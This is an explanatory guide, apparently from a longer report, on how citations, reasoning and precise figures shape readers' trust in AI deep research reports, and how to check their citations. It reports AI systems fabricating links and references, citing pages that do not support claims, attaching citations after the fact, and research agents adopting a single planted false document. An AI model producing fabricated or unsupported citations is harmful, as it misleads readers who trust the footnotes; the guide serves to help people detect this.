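A deep research system can take half an hour, far longer than the waits in these experiments, so the wait could affect trust quite differently. It would also affect only the person who asked for the report, because a colleague who receives the PDF doesn't see the wait.

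### When poor form is a warning

Some readers distrust prose that sounds generic or mechanical, but they aren't necessarily detecting errors. One participant in the study by Akpinar and colleagues called a model-edited abstract "very abrupt and robotic". The same person blamed a model for the "unnecessarily complicated phrases" in an abstract that a human had written. Even correctly guessing that a model wrote the text would help little with a deep research report, since the reader already knows that.

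Reasoning that readers find unhelpful is a slightly better warning that an answer is wrong. In the exam-problem study, participants rated the full trace as unhelpful in 43.5% of their responses. In those cases they accepted only 36% of the answers, against 87% when they found the trace helpful, and judged the answers more accurately (67% against 56%). The published rates imply that about 56% of the answers with unhelpful traces were wrong, compared with 45% of the others. This gives a likelihood ratio of roughly 0.78, which would lower the probability that a claim in the invented report is correct from 80% to about 76%. This may overstate the value of the warning, because some participants may have called a trace unhelpful only because they already doubted the answer.

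Contradictions are probably a stronger warning, because two incompatible statements can't both be true. Some participants in the study by Sun and colleagues became wary when the reasoning and the answer didn't match. Suppose that in the invented report, visible contradictions affect 2 of the 80 true claims and 4 of the 20 false ones. A claim with a contradiction is then only 33% likely to be true. A claim without one is 83% likely to be true, hardly more than the starting 80%, because 16 of the 20 false claims have no visible contradiction.

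## What citations do to readers' trust

Unlike layout and tone, a citation is attached to a single claim, so it could help a reader of the invented report find the false claims. Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether citations help people spot mistakes or only raise their trust, and on whether readers care how good the citations are.

### Citations that few people check

In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) built a website where people could ask a chatbot anything. In March 2024, 303 participants asked ten questions each and rated their trust in every answer from 1 to 10. The answers came from ChatGPT and were cut to three sentences if they were longer. Each participant saw zero, one or five citations per answer. The software found citations by searching Google for pages relevant to the finished answer, so ChatGPT hadn't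 used them to write it. For 87 of the 197 participants who saw citations, the software instead used random ones from other people's questions.

Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five. The difference between one and five wasn't significant. The extra search made answers with citations appear slightly later, but the delay probably doesn't explain the higher trust, since Tan and colleagues found that waiting had no significant effect on trustworthiness ratings.

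In a regression that accounted for demographics, including citations raised trust ratings by 0.39 points, but the ratings were 0.27 points lower when those citations were random. Ding and colleagues conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random. But these figures put answers with random citations only about 0.13 points above answers with none, and with roughly 870 ratings in the random group, chance could easily produce a gap that small.

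The penalty for random citations is also hard to explain. Participants could see where a citation led only by hovering over its number, which displayed the web address. The study counts hovering as checking, although it doesn't show that anyone read the page. Participants checked citations in only 193 of 1,976 cited answers (9.77%). For so few answers to lower the average by 0.27 points, trust in them would have had to fall by about 2.7 points. But checked answers with random citations averaged 7.55, only about 0.6 points below the average for all cited answers. Participants who had checked a random citation didn't become less trusting on later questions either. The penalty may be partly a chance difference between the groups, especially because the regression treats each participant's ten ratings as if they came from ten people.

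Participants who checked an answer's random citations trusted it no more than participants trusted answers without citations (7.55 against 7.73, p = 0.38). The study draws on the philosopher Annette Baier's work to treat trust as "anti-monitoring", meaning that people don't keep watch over what they trust. On that view, participants who already doubted an answer were more likely to check it, so the result doesn't prove that checking removed the trust gained from citations.

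### The same text with good and bad references

Li and Aral (2025), in *Human Trust in AI Search*, kept the text the same for everyone. They took the answers that Google's AI Overviews gave to nine questions on topics such as gun control, vaccines and inflation, and showed them to 4,927 people, a sample meant to represent American adults. Participants rated each answer for accuracy, believability, bias, completeness and trustworthiness, which the researchers averaged into a trust score from 1 to 7. They also rated their willingness to share the answer with a friend. The table compares each presentation with a plain AI answer:

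| Presentation | Trust | Willingness to share |
|---|---|---|
| With references | +0.091 | +0.121 |
| With highlights showing uncertainty | −0.157 | −0.179 |
| With the percentage of users who found it helpful | +0.018 | +0.022 |
| With an explanation of how AI search works | −0.011 | +0.011 |
| As an ordinary search result | +0.043 | +0.141 |

References raised trust by only about 1.5% of the scale's length. In the study by Ding and colleagues, one citation raised trust by about 4%.

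To test whether validity mattered, Li and Aral made a second version of seven answers with one bad reference in each. The bad reference was a broken link in five answers and a working link to something irrelevant in the other two. Trust was only 0.021 points lower with the bad reference, which wasn't a significant difference. Participants spent the most time on the first answer they saw, but even there a bad reference had no significant effect. Li and Aral conclude that references raise trust even when they are "hallucinated, invalid or broken". They replaced only one reference per answer, though, so the test doesn't show what happens when every reference is bad.

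The researchers left two answers out of this comparison because Google's original versions were already wrong. One, on how governments fight inflation, suggested more public spending and lower taxes, which are remedies for deflation, and cited an article called "7 Ways Governments Fight Deflation". Inflation was nevertheless one of only three topics on which references significantly raised trust, along with civilian oversight of the police and jobs replaced by AI. The effect was not significant for gun control, immigration, tax, healthcare, vaccines or climate change. Estimates for single topics are noisier than the overall average, so references may still have had a small effect on some of these.

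References raised trust more among people without a college degree, people who didn't work in technology, and Democrats. These groups trusted AI answers less than graduates, technology workers and Republicans did. The paper's conclusion also includes people with little experience of AI, but its results section reports no significant difference by how often people used AI.

People trusted the text slightly more when they thought it was an ordinary search result, but the evidence for this is weak. When Li and Aral randomly reshuffled the group assignments 500 times, a gap in trust that large appeared in 27% of the reshuffles. The evidence was stronger for the gap in willingness to share, where the figure was 2.4%, and for the effect of references on trust, where it was 3%. The search result also had a different layout, so the AI label may not be the only cause.

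The highlights were green where Google had supposedly found similar content online, and orange where it had found conflicting content or nothing relevant. Li and Aral report that highlighting lowered trust whether it showed high or low confidence. But participants saw either both colours or orange alone, never green alone, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of high confidence. Orange alone lowered trust by 0.34 points more than both colours together. If participants saw the two versions about equally often, answers with both colours lost almost no trust, given the average drop of 0.157. Some of the distrust may also have been deserved, because the researchers used orange for claims that other online sources contradicted.

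Showing participants the percentage of users who had found an answer helpful had almost no effect on trust on average, because high percentages raised trust and low ones lowered it. Trust was 0.21 points lower when the percentage was 5–35% than when it was 65–95%.

Participants who saw references spent about six seconds longer on each page and clicked slightly more. The click count includes every click on the page, even those on the rating scales, so it doesn't show how many people opened a source.

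### When sources reveal a mistake

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, used questions with known answers, so they could test whether sources made people more accurate. Each of 308 participants answered eight factual questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, with help from a fictional AI called Theta. Theta was right half the time, though participants didn't know this. Its answers came with or without an explanation, and with or without three links. The last column gives d′, calculated from the published percentages:

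| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when it was right | Agreed when it was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

Without sources, participants agreed with Theta more often when it was wrong than when it was right. The researchers had chosen questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the wrong answers probably seemed more plausible. Sources cut agreement with wrong answers by 10 percentage points, or by 6 when there was also an explanation. They also increased agreement with right answers, so participants became more discerning. Even with sources, participants were barely better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones.

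The sources in this experiment were real, relevant and mostly accurate, so a participant who opened one had a good chance of finding the right answer. Kim and colleagues warn that junk sources or broken links presumably wouldn't help and might make an answer look more trustworthy. Sources also help less when the AI has copied a mistake from them.

Of the 308 participants, 189 never opened a source, and participants opened one for only about a quarter of the answers that had sources. When Theta was wrong, participants gave the right answer 37.0% of the time if they opened a source, 24.2% if they had sources but didn't open any, and 19.5% if they had no sources. Participants chose whether to open sources, so those who did may have been more careful to begin with.

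People check more when someone is watching. In a preliminary study by the same researchers, 16 people thought aloud while using ChatGPT, and they clicked sources at a rate of 64%. In 11 cases, participants answered correctly even though ChatGPT had given a wrong answer, and they had checked sources in seven of those. But in 4 of the 30 cases where participants checked sources, they still agreed with a wrong answer.

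An expression of doubt might prompt readers to check an answer's source. In a pilot study with six participants, Sohn, Hong and Park added "I'm not sure" to some answers and gave some answers a source unrelated to the question (*Verbalized Uncertainty and Citation Match in LLM Question Answering*). Participants checked the source 70% of the time when the answer expressed doubt and 30% when it didn't. After checking, they accepted 58% of answers with a matching source and 16% of those with an unrelated one.

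The pilot had six participants, too few to rely on, and its published figures are inconsistent. They imply that participants who didn't check the sources accepted about 99% of answers with unrelated sources but only 62% of those with matching ones, even though they couldn't tell the two apart without checking. Half of the chatbot's answers in the pilot were wrong, as were half of Theta's in the study by Kim and colleagues, but the pilot doesn't report whether participants rejected the wrong ones. The acceptance rate for answers with unrelated sources doesn't show this, because those answers can still be true.

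### Choosing between two answers

Another way to study citations is to let people choose between answers. Miroyan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Search Arena*, ran a public website where visitors put a question to two anonymous AI systems with web search and voted for the better answer. They collected about 12,000 votes between March and May 2025 and estimated how much each feature of an answer was associated with winning. For answers A and B, the model is roughly:

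log-odds that A wins = difference in the systems' strength + β × difference in the feature

The coefficient (β) for the number of citations was 0.209. If two systems were equally strong, an answer that was one unit higher in citations on the study's normalized scale would have a 55% chance of winning.

The researchers then had an AI model judge whether the cited pages supported the claims in about 800 conversations. The coefficient was 0.29 for supporting citations and 0.27 for irrelevant ones, so voters seemed to favour both about equally. Citations that contradicted the claim had no significant effect. Answers that cited technology sites, community blogs or social media did slightly better, and those that cited Wikipedia did slightly worse.

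Miroyan and colleagues stress that these are correlations. Voters also preferred longer answers, which have room for more citations, and answers with many citations may be better in other ways.

Researchers seem less swayed by the number of citations. *SciArena* (2025) describes a similar website for questions about scientific literature, where the early votes came from 102 researchers who had each published at least two peer-reviewed papers and received an hour's training. The number of citations had only a weak association with votes (coefficient 0.039). Supporting citations had a positive association (0.155), while irrelevant or contradicting citations had a negative association (−0.154).

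Hou, Daumé and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data*, reanalysed 12,249 of these votes and controlled for the length of the answers and how much their content differed. An answer with one standard deviation more citations, relative to its rival, was 3.5 percentage points less likely to win. But an answer whose citations were more diverse by the same margin was 1.8 points more likely to win. The measure of diversity is:

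diversity = −Σ p × log₂(p)

Here p is each source's share of the citations. Four citations to the same paper score 0, and four citations to four different papers score 2. These readers apparently wanted a broad range of sources without a citation on every clause. A much smaller dataset of 169 comparisons showed the same pattern, and its readers also penalized answers whose citations didn't match the reference list.

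*OmniScientist* (2025), however, reports that in votes on literature reviews, answers with more citations consistently scored higher, and a large difference in the number of citations was almost decisive. This preference may be reasonable, since much of the purpose of a literature review is to find the relevant papers.

A high citation count doesn't mean the citations are reliable. *LegalCiteTrust* (2026) tested systems that write long Chinese legal research reports and found a correlation of −0.92 between a system's number of references and the trustworthiness of its citations. A reader who picked the system with the most footnotes would probably have got less reliable citations. According to the paper, the correlation doesn't mean that fewer citations are better, because a legal report needs enough authorities.

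### Why the results conflict

Readers can react to a bad citation only if they notice it, which probably explains much of the disagreement about validity. Li and Aral changed one link per answer, and participants had to click it to discover the problem. Voters in Search Arena also had to open a page to see that it was irrelevant. Researchers voting in SciArena saw authors' names and dates in the text, so they may have recognized some papers as irrelevant without opening them. One researcher in *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools* (2026) described such a case: "I'm sure that's a real citation, but there really is no connection." However, systems that cite accurately may also write better answers, so the SciArena votes don't prove that anyone noticed the bad citations.

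The number of citations is easy to see, but people may need something to compare it with. Each participant in the experiment by Ding and colleagues always saw the same number, so nobody could compare an answer with one citation to an answer with five, whereas visitors to Search Arena saw two answers side by side. The five citations in the experiment were also listed together, so they didn't cover more claims than a single citation did. In a report, however, a higher count can mean that more claims have a source.

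Whether sources seem to help or harm depends partly on what researchers measure, as the study by Kim and colleagues shows most clearly. When Theta gave a wrong answer without an explanation, adding sources raised participants' ratings of how well it justified the answer from 2.81 to 3.90 out of 7. Their confidence in their own final answers rose from 4.92 to 5.43. Yet they agreed with the wrong answer less often. Had the researchers collected only the ratings, they might have concluded that sources made wrong answers more persuasive.

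Readers' trust ratings don't always match their behaviour or the quality of what they read. When 26 people used *PaperTrail* (2026), an interface that links claims to evidence, they reported less trust in the AI but didn't rely on it significantly less. Participants in *Trust Me on This* (2026) saw pairs of answers of known quality and didn't always trust the better one more.

The tasks also differed. Participants in the study by Kim and colleagues had to give their own answer, which was a reason to open a source, while those in the other two experiments only had to rate what they read.

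The study supports an association between opening a relevant source and making fewer mistakes, while trust ratings can rise whether or not anyone opens one. The evidence doesn't quite fit the conclusion that sources mislead everyone who leaves them unopened, because participants who had sources but didn't open them still resisted Theta's wrong answers slightly more often than participants without sources did (24.2% against 19.5%). The study doesn't explain this difference.

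### From short answers to long reports

Most of this evidence comes from answers of a few sentences or a few hundred words, which are much shorter than AI-generated research reports. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) found that reports from OpenAI's and Qwen's systems averaged about 5,000 to 7,000 tokens, and Gemini's more than 9,000. A token is typically about three quarters of a word, so even the lowest of these averages is about 3,750 words.

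The finding that people seldom check citations probably applies to long reports too, and checking may be even rarer there. A study participant with one question and three links could check the answer with a click, but a reader of the invented report has 100 claims and 40 sources. If 18 of the 20 false claims have citations and the reader checks one citation in ten at random, they would check about two of those false claims and leave about 16 unchecked. The page design may not encourage them to check more. *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References* (2026) examined 1,517 references in nine AI systems and concluded that interfaces often reduce them to "static decorations". However, someone who needs a report for an important decision has more reason to check than a paid participant answering a quiz question.

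The increase in trust from citations is harder to generalize to deep research reports. The experiments compared answers with and without citations, but nearly every deep research report has them. Readers might therefore notice missing citations more than present ones, though none of these experiments tested that.

The benefit of sources could also be modest. A report usually explains its claims, so the closest comparison in the study by Kim and colleagues is between explanations with and without sources. If readers of the invented report behaved the same way, adding sources would reduce the false claims they accepted from about 16.6 to 15.4 out of 20, and they would accept about one more of the 80 true claims. These figures are only illustrative, because the experiment's questions were unusually misleading and each answer contained one main claim to check.

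The closest thing to a test with full reports is a small comparison in *SciArena*. Four researchers spent an hour on each of several platforms, including the deep research systems from OpenAI and Gemini, asking their own literature questions. They found that the longer reports sometimes contained more useful information for exploratory questions but took longer to arrive. The comparison didn't vary the citations or measure whether the researchers believed false claims. No published experiment seems to do both with full-length reports, so how much citations affect their readers' trust is still unknown.

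## How to check a report's citations

Checking a citation can take anything from one click to an afternoon of reading. Few readers will thoroughly check all 40 sources in the invented report, so it helps to know what each kind of check can find. The table lists the quickest checks first.

| Check | Errors it catches | Errors it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Does the link open? | Dead or mistyped addresses | Working links to pages that don't support the sentence |
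| Did the work ever exist? | Fabricated citations, meaning references to works or pages that never existed | Real works that have nothing to do with the claim |
| Do the author, title and date match? | Missing authors, wrong years, details of two works mixed together | Accurate references to the wrong work |
| Does the passage support the sentence? | Misattribution, exaggeration, lost qualifications | Mistakes in the source itself |
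| Is the source reliable? | False or weak claims that the report copied faithfully | Good evidence that the report left out |
| Does the report omit contrary sources? | One-sided selection | Evidence that the reader's own search doesn't find |

Readers can run the quick checks on a whole reference list, and software can do much of this checking. For an important claim, a reader can go straight to the cited passage, because finding it also shows that the source exists.

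### Dead links and invented ones

A link may fail because the page has since disappeared or because the model made up the address. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) used the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, to tell the two apart. If their software requested an address and got an error or no reply, they looked for an archived copy from any date. They called the address stale if they found a copy and hallucinated if they didn't.

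Across ten systems from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, 5–18% of the cited links didn't resolve and 3–13% were hallucinated. The two deep research agents hallucinated 10.7% of their links, compared with 4.8% for the eight models with ordinary web search. But Google's agent had the highest rate of all (13.3%) and supplied nearly three quarters of the two agents' links, while OpenAI's agent had one of the lowest rates (3.5%). The difference may therefore be due more to Google's agent than to deep research in general.

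Systems that cited more didn't make fewer errors per citation. On a second set of questions, GPT-5.1 gave about 46 links per answer and 8.5% of them failed, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave about 11 and 4.2% failed. Failure rates also varied by subject, from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. Newer models have replaced all of those tested, so current rates may differ. At the rates for OpenAI's agent, a report with 40 links would have about four dead links, including one or two invented ones.

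The archive has never saved some real pages, and if one of them goes offline, this method wrongly counts it as hallucinated. Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds, but this gap could make them too high. Automated checks can also fail on live pages, because many academic publishers block software. When the researchers used a real browser to revisit 383 addresses that had returned a "forbidden" code, only 0.3% were dead. A reader whose link checker reports an error should open the link in a browser before searching the archive.

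The same researchers released urlhealth, a free tool that labels each address live, dead, likely hallucinated or unknown. Three models used it to correct their own answers, and their share of non-resolving links fell from between 4.9% and 16.0% to under 1%. The tool has limits:

- It searches the archive only when a site replies that the page can't be found, and labels most other failures unknown. Between 10% and 20% of the addresses in the experiment ended up in that group.
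- A model has to act on the results. GPT-5 nano, a smaller model, kept proposing addresses that the tool had already flagged.
- It doesn't test whether a page supports the sentence, and a model can replace a dead link with a live but irrelevant one.

If more systems remove their dead links before showing a report, a working link will be even weaker evidence that a citation is good.

### Finding the work and matching its details

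The quickest way to check a cited paper or book is to search for its exact title. Zhao, Wang and colleagues did this for 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers in *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026). They looked up the titles in two scholarly databases, used a language model to remove non-academic sources and repair garbled titles, and searched Google Scholar for the rest.

Some titles still had no match, but a small share had failed to match even before language models came into use. Zhao and colleagues therefore counted only the increase above that earlier level, and estimated 146,932 fabricated citations in 2025 across four collections of papers. The method can't identify which references are fabricated. A reader who can't find a title can't be sure it is fabricated either, because the work may be a government report or a foreign-language article that the databases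 don't cover.

A familiar author's name often reassures readers. In *How Researchers Navigate Accountability, Transparency, and Trust When Using AI Tools*, 15 researchers, mostly doctoral students, thought aloud while exploring scientific literature with AI tools. All 15 relied on signs of credibility such as authors they knew, citation counts and where a paper had appeared. But Zhao and colleagues found that real researchers named in fabricated citations had 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable genuine citations. Recognizing an author is therefore a good reason to look for the paper in that author's list of publications rather than skip the check.

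Eight of the 15 researchers also checked by hand, often going over the same names and years several times. One read abstracts first "just to make sure that it's not hallucinating". Reading the abstract is more useful, because rechecking a date can't show whether the paper is relevant.

Citations to real works often get details wrong too. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) asked three models with web search for complete references to 931 papers, giving them each paper's title and first author. The models got 83.6% of the fields right, but only 50.9% of the references had no errors. Accuracy was 27.7 percentage points lower for recent papers than for the most cited ones, which suggests the models relied partly on memory even though they could search.

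The errors clustered within references. Each reference had about eight scored fields, so if the errors had been independent, only about 23% of references would have been fully correct. Sometimes a single field was wrong, such as a page number. In other cases the model had substituted a different work, so the author, title and venue were all wrong. A reader who finds one of those three wrong should check the other two. To correct a reference, it's safest to copy the publisher's record. The researchers' tool, clibib, retrieves such records automatically, and when the models revised their references using these records, 78.3% became fully correct.

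Many mismatches are harmless. *Testing Our Foundations* (2026), an audit of references in computing education papers, found 225 errors in author lists, usually missing names. But it also found 188 acceptable variants and 229 cases in which the publisher's database didn't match a reference that looked fine in the paper itself. A preprint and its journal version can have different years. If the title and authors lead to one clear work, a wrong year is probably a slip.

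### Does the passage support the sentence?

This check takes longer because the reader has to find the right passage and compare it with every part of the claim. The grading instructions in *CompareDR* (2026), a benchmark for deep research reports, can serve as a guide for human readers too. They tell the grader to preserve conditions, dates, scale and denominators, and to choose among these grades for a cited claim:

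- Supported: the source backs the whole claim.
- Partial: the source backs only some of it. If the invented report says that a scheme cut waiting times by 30% nationwide, and the source found that cut in one hospital, the support is partial.
- Contradicted: the source conflicts with the claim. A result obtained under different conditions isn't necessarily a contradiction.
- Insufficient material: the available text doesn't settle the question, perhaps because the page is behind a paywall.

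The instructions also distinguish whether a citation supports a claim from whether the claim is true. If the cited page doesn't mention the 30% but another study confirms it, the claim may be true, but the citation still doesn't support it.

A sentence without a citation may depend on a source cited earlier in the paragraph. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) warn in *DEER*, another benchmark, that checkers usually test only the sentences with explicit citations. Their software traces an uncited sentence back to the earlier sentences it depends on and checks it against the sources cited there. A reader can do the same, and should treat an important claim as unsupported if it can't be traced to a source.

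A 2023 audit of four generative search engines, which Rao and colleagues recount, found that citations fully supported only 51.5% of sentences. Newer models produce better links, but the cited pages may still not support the text. The accuracy scores mentioned earlier from *Cited but Not Verified* ranged from 39% to 77% for 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. These scores are the share of citations that supported the facts in the sentence. Yet for each model, at least 94% of the links worked and at least 80% of the cited pages were on topic.

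Checking only that links work and pages are on topic can miss many bad citations. Only one of GPT-5.4's 2,159 links failed. At its error rates, a report with 40 citations would have no dead links, two or three off-topic pages and about 21 citations that didn't support their sentences. The last number could be lower in reality, because the test applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it and counted uncertain cases as failures.

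As the limit on searches and other tool calls rose from 2 to 150, GPT-5.4's support rate fell from 79% to 17% and Claude Opus 4.6's fell from 80% to 58%, although nearly all the links still worked. The experiment covered only two models, but it gives readers a reason not to treat a long search as a sign of careful citation.

The failure rate also depends heavily on how support is defined. In *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a test of AI agents on unsolved biomedical questions, an AI judge assessed 4,649 citations to real papers. It rated 37.4% as fully supporting the claim, 46.7% as partly supporting it and 15.9% as pointing to the wrong paper. The failure rate rises from 16% to 63% if partial support counts as a failure. A second AI judge put the share of wrong papers at 10.6%.

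A citation can be real and still come from the wrong field. *BizSage* (2026) reports that one research agent, InternAgent-1.5, had only five fabricated citations in 20 literature surveys, but that about 40% of its real ones came from unrelated fields. Similarly, *Beyond fabrication* (2026) found that most unsupported numbers in papers by AI research agents were real but attached to the wrong source (covered in the next section).

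### DeepTRACE's eight measures

Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, in *DeepTRACE*, combined several of these checks in an audit of AI search engines and deep research agents. They asked 303 questions, of which 168 were about debated issues and 135 came from experts in various fields. Software split each answer into statements and built two grids, with a row for each statement and a column for each source. One grid recorded which sources each statement cited, and the other recorded which sources supported it. Comparing the grids gives two measures of citation quality:

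citation accuracy = supporting citations / all citations

citation thoroughness = supporting citations / all supporting statement–source pairs

Suppose an answer has seven citations, of which four support their statements, and the second grid contains ten supporting pairs. Accuracy is 4/7, or 57%, and thoroughness is 4/10, or 40%. The table shows all eight measures for three of the deep research agents, as of 27 August 2025:

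| Measure | What it counts | GPT-5 | Perplexity | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided answers | Answers to debate questions without points on both sides | 54.7% | 63.1% | 80.1% |
| Overconfident answers | One-sided answers in a very confident tone | 15.2% | 5.6% | 11.2% |
| Relevant statements | Statements that help answer the question | 87.5% | 22.5% | 12.4% |
| Uncited sources | Listed sources that no statement cites | 0.0% | 57.5% | 14.5% |
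| Unsupported statements | Relevant statements that no listed source supports | 12.5% | 97.5% | 53.6% |
| Source necessity | Listed sources needed to support the relevant statements | 87.5% | 5.5% | 33.1% |
| Citation accuracy | See formula | 79.1% | 58.0% | 50.3% |
| Citation thoroughness | See formula | 87.5% | 9.1% | 27.1% |

The paper's measures are more useful than its exact scores. Three of GPT-5's scores are exactly 87.5% and a fourth is 12.5%, which is odd for measures defined so differently. Perplexity's scores are hard to reconcile, since more than half of its citations were accurate but almost none of its relevant statements had support. The paper gives Gemini's citation accuracy as 40.3% in the text and 50.3% in the table. The AI judge that decided whether sources supported statements agreed only moderately with human annotators (a correlation of 0.62 on 100 tasks).

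Readers can easily check for uncited sources by comparing the source list with the footnotes. If a report lists 40 sources but cites only 20 of them in its footnotes, the list makes the research look broader than the evidence behind its claims.

### Correct citations that the system didn't use

Suppose a report cites a page for the claim that Berlin is the capital of Germany, and the page confirms it. The citation is correct, but the model may have produced the answer from its training data and then picked the page because it matched. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in Retrieval Augmented Generation Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2025) calls a citation faithful only if the source supports the claim and also influenced what the model wrote.

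Researchers tested how Command R+, a model designed to answer from documents, cites its sources. Asked who played Apollo Creed in *Rocky*, it answered "Carl Weathers" and cited its sources. The researchers then added the words "Carl Weathers" to a passage about Richard Nixon's 1974 State of the Union address and gave it to the model along with the original documents. The model gave the same answer but now also cited the Nixon passage, which contained nothing about the film.

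When Wallat and colleagues planted phrases in random documents, the model cited those documents in 12% of the cases where it repeated its original statement. The rate was 57% for documents the model had earlier judged relevant but hadn't cited. They summarize this as "up to 57%" of citations lacking faithfulness, but that figure is the highest rate for doctored documents in one model's short answers, so it doesn't show how many ordinary citations are unfaithful.

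A correct but unfaithful citation is still useful to a reader who only wants to know whether a claim is true, but it is more of a problem for one who wants to know how the report reached its conclusion. If the model started with an answer and looked for a page that supported it, the reader can't tell from the footnote whether the model considered the pages that contradicted it. Wallat and colleagues regard citations added after the text is written, as in Anthropic's research system, as unfaithful by design.

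A citation is faithful if the source affected the answer. Readers can't check this by opening the source, because faithful and unfaithful citations can look identical. An activity log may show whether the system opened the page, but not whether it used the page in its answer.

### Unreliable sources and missing ones

A report can quote a source accurately and still be wrong because the source is wrong. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a single credible-looking but false document often led deep research agents to adopt its conclusion in their reports. Telling the agents to verify evidence, and having another agent check the finished report, reduced the problem but didn't eliminate it. Readers shouldn't assume the system has screened its sources.

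To judge a source, a reader can find out who produced it and how they got their information, trace the claim to the original data, and look for confirmation from someone who didn't rely on that data.

Looking for omissions usually takes the most work of any check, because the reader has to search for material outside the report. In the DeepTRACE audit, the share of one-sided answers to debate questions ranged from 54.7% for GPT-5's deep research agent to 94.8% for Microsoft Copilot's Think Deeper mode, excluding one You.com agent with a reported rate of zero. Some of this one-sidedness reflects the questions, such as why alternative energy can't effectively replace fossil fuels, which invites arguments for one side. But the test was also lenient, since it counted an answer as two-sided if it included a single opposing statement.

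GPT-5's agent gave one-sided answers whichever side of a debate the question favoured. A reader can therefore check a report by asking the system the opposite question and seeing which sources appear only in the second report. The reader should also search outside the system for critics, failed replications and corrections, because both reports may miss the same evidence.

### How many citations to check

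Suppose that the invented report has 40 citations, of which 4 are bad, and a reader checks some at random. The chance of finding at least one bad citation is:

P(at least one) = 1 − C(N − K, n) / C(N, n)

Here N is the number of citations, K is the number of bad ones, n is the number checked, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that every citation checked is good. For ten checks, it works out as:

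36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × … × 27/31 ≈ 0.30

A reader who checks ten citations will therefore find at least one bad one about 70% of the time. Checking 16 raises the chance to 88%, and checking 17 raises it above 90%. These figures assume that the reader recognizes every bad citation they open. If they recognize only four in five, the chance with ten checks falls to about 60%.

If 10 of the 40 citations were bad, ten chosen at random would all be good less than 4% of the time, so finding no errors in ten random checks makes it unlikely that the report is that poor. The report could still contain a few errors, and Zhao and colleagues found that fabricated citations tend to be scattered thinly across many papers. If only one of the 40 citations is bad, ten random checks have a 25% chance of finding it, and a 90% chance requires 36 checks.

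A random check of a report's citations can miss the most important one. It is as likely to find a bad citation for a background detail, which may do no harm, as one behind the main recommendation, which can make the whole report misleading. To find the claims that matter, the reader can start from the conclusion and ask whether it would change if each supporting claim were false.

Suppose the conclusion rests on five citations, and one of them is among the four bad ones. A reader with time for ten checks can start with those five, which guarantees checking the bad one, and then choose five at random from the other 35. The random checks have a 38% chance of finding at least one of the three remaining bad citations. Only the random checks give a fair idea of the error rate elsewhere in the report, so the reader should keep the two results separate.

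## Exact figures, dates and names: why detail persuades and how to trace it

Suppose one sentence in the invented report gives a share as "37.4% in March 2025" and another gives it as "over a third recently". If a person had written them, the first would probably be better researched. A language model can write either version just as easily, so readers can infer much less from the decimal place about where the figure came from. However, the exact version gives them something definite to trace.

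### Why people trust detail

Listeners routinely infer more from a remark than its words contain. The philosopher Paul Grice explained this by the unspoken rules of cooperative conversation, which Zhang and Schwarz (2013), in *The power of precise numbers*, summarize as four maxims:

- Quality: say only what you know to be true.
- Quantity: give as much information as the listener needs, and no more.
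- Relation: keep to what is relevant.
- Manner: don't be more complicated than necessary.

People often break these rules, but listeners generally assume that a speaker is trying to follow them. They therefore take an exact figure to mean that the speaker knows it that precisely and thinks the precision matters. In a pilot study, 45 people considered two reports of a marathon winner's time, 2 hours 48 minutes and 2 hours 48 minutes 2.92 seconds. Neither report mentioned the runner-up, but 82% thought the second was more likely to convey that the runner-up had finished close behind.

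Speakers also have a reason not to be more exact than their knowledge allows. Yaniv and Foster, in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty* (1995), describe a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness, in which a vague estimate is more likely to be right but less useful. In one of their studies, people compared two estimates of the number of UN member countries in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300". They knew that the correct answer was 159, which only the wider range contains, but 90% preferred the narrow one. A near miss can be more useful than a range too wide to act on, so a writer who wants to please readers has a reason to risk being wrong.

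People seem to balance accuracy and informativeness fairly well. Goldsmith, Koriat and Weinberg-Eliezer (2002) found that people answering from memory adjust the precision of their answers to serve both goals. Welsh, Navarro and Begg found that more precise estimates tended to be more accurate, and that precision provided information about an estimate beyond its confidence rating. The number of digits in a stranger's answer is therefore a somewhat valid cue to how much they know.

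Listeners treat precision as a sign of confidence. Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer (2014) asked 187 undergraduates to judge how confident other people had been in ten answers to geography questions, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*. The undergraduates thought the answerers were more confident when the answers had more digits, such as 20.85 miles rather than 21, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* explains. In a second experiment, people played a game like *The Price Is Right* with suggestions from an audience, and preferred advisers who said "$63" to those who said "$60". Both experiments concern how confident an adviser seems and don't test whether the adviser is right.

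A round number can look suspicious even when it is accurate. *Round Numbers Can Sharpen Cognition* (Nguyen, Hofman and Goldstein, 2022) recounts that a team once measured Mount Everest at exactly 29,000 feet but reported the false figure of 29,002 so that nobody would think they had rounded.

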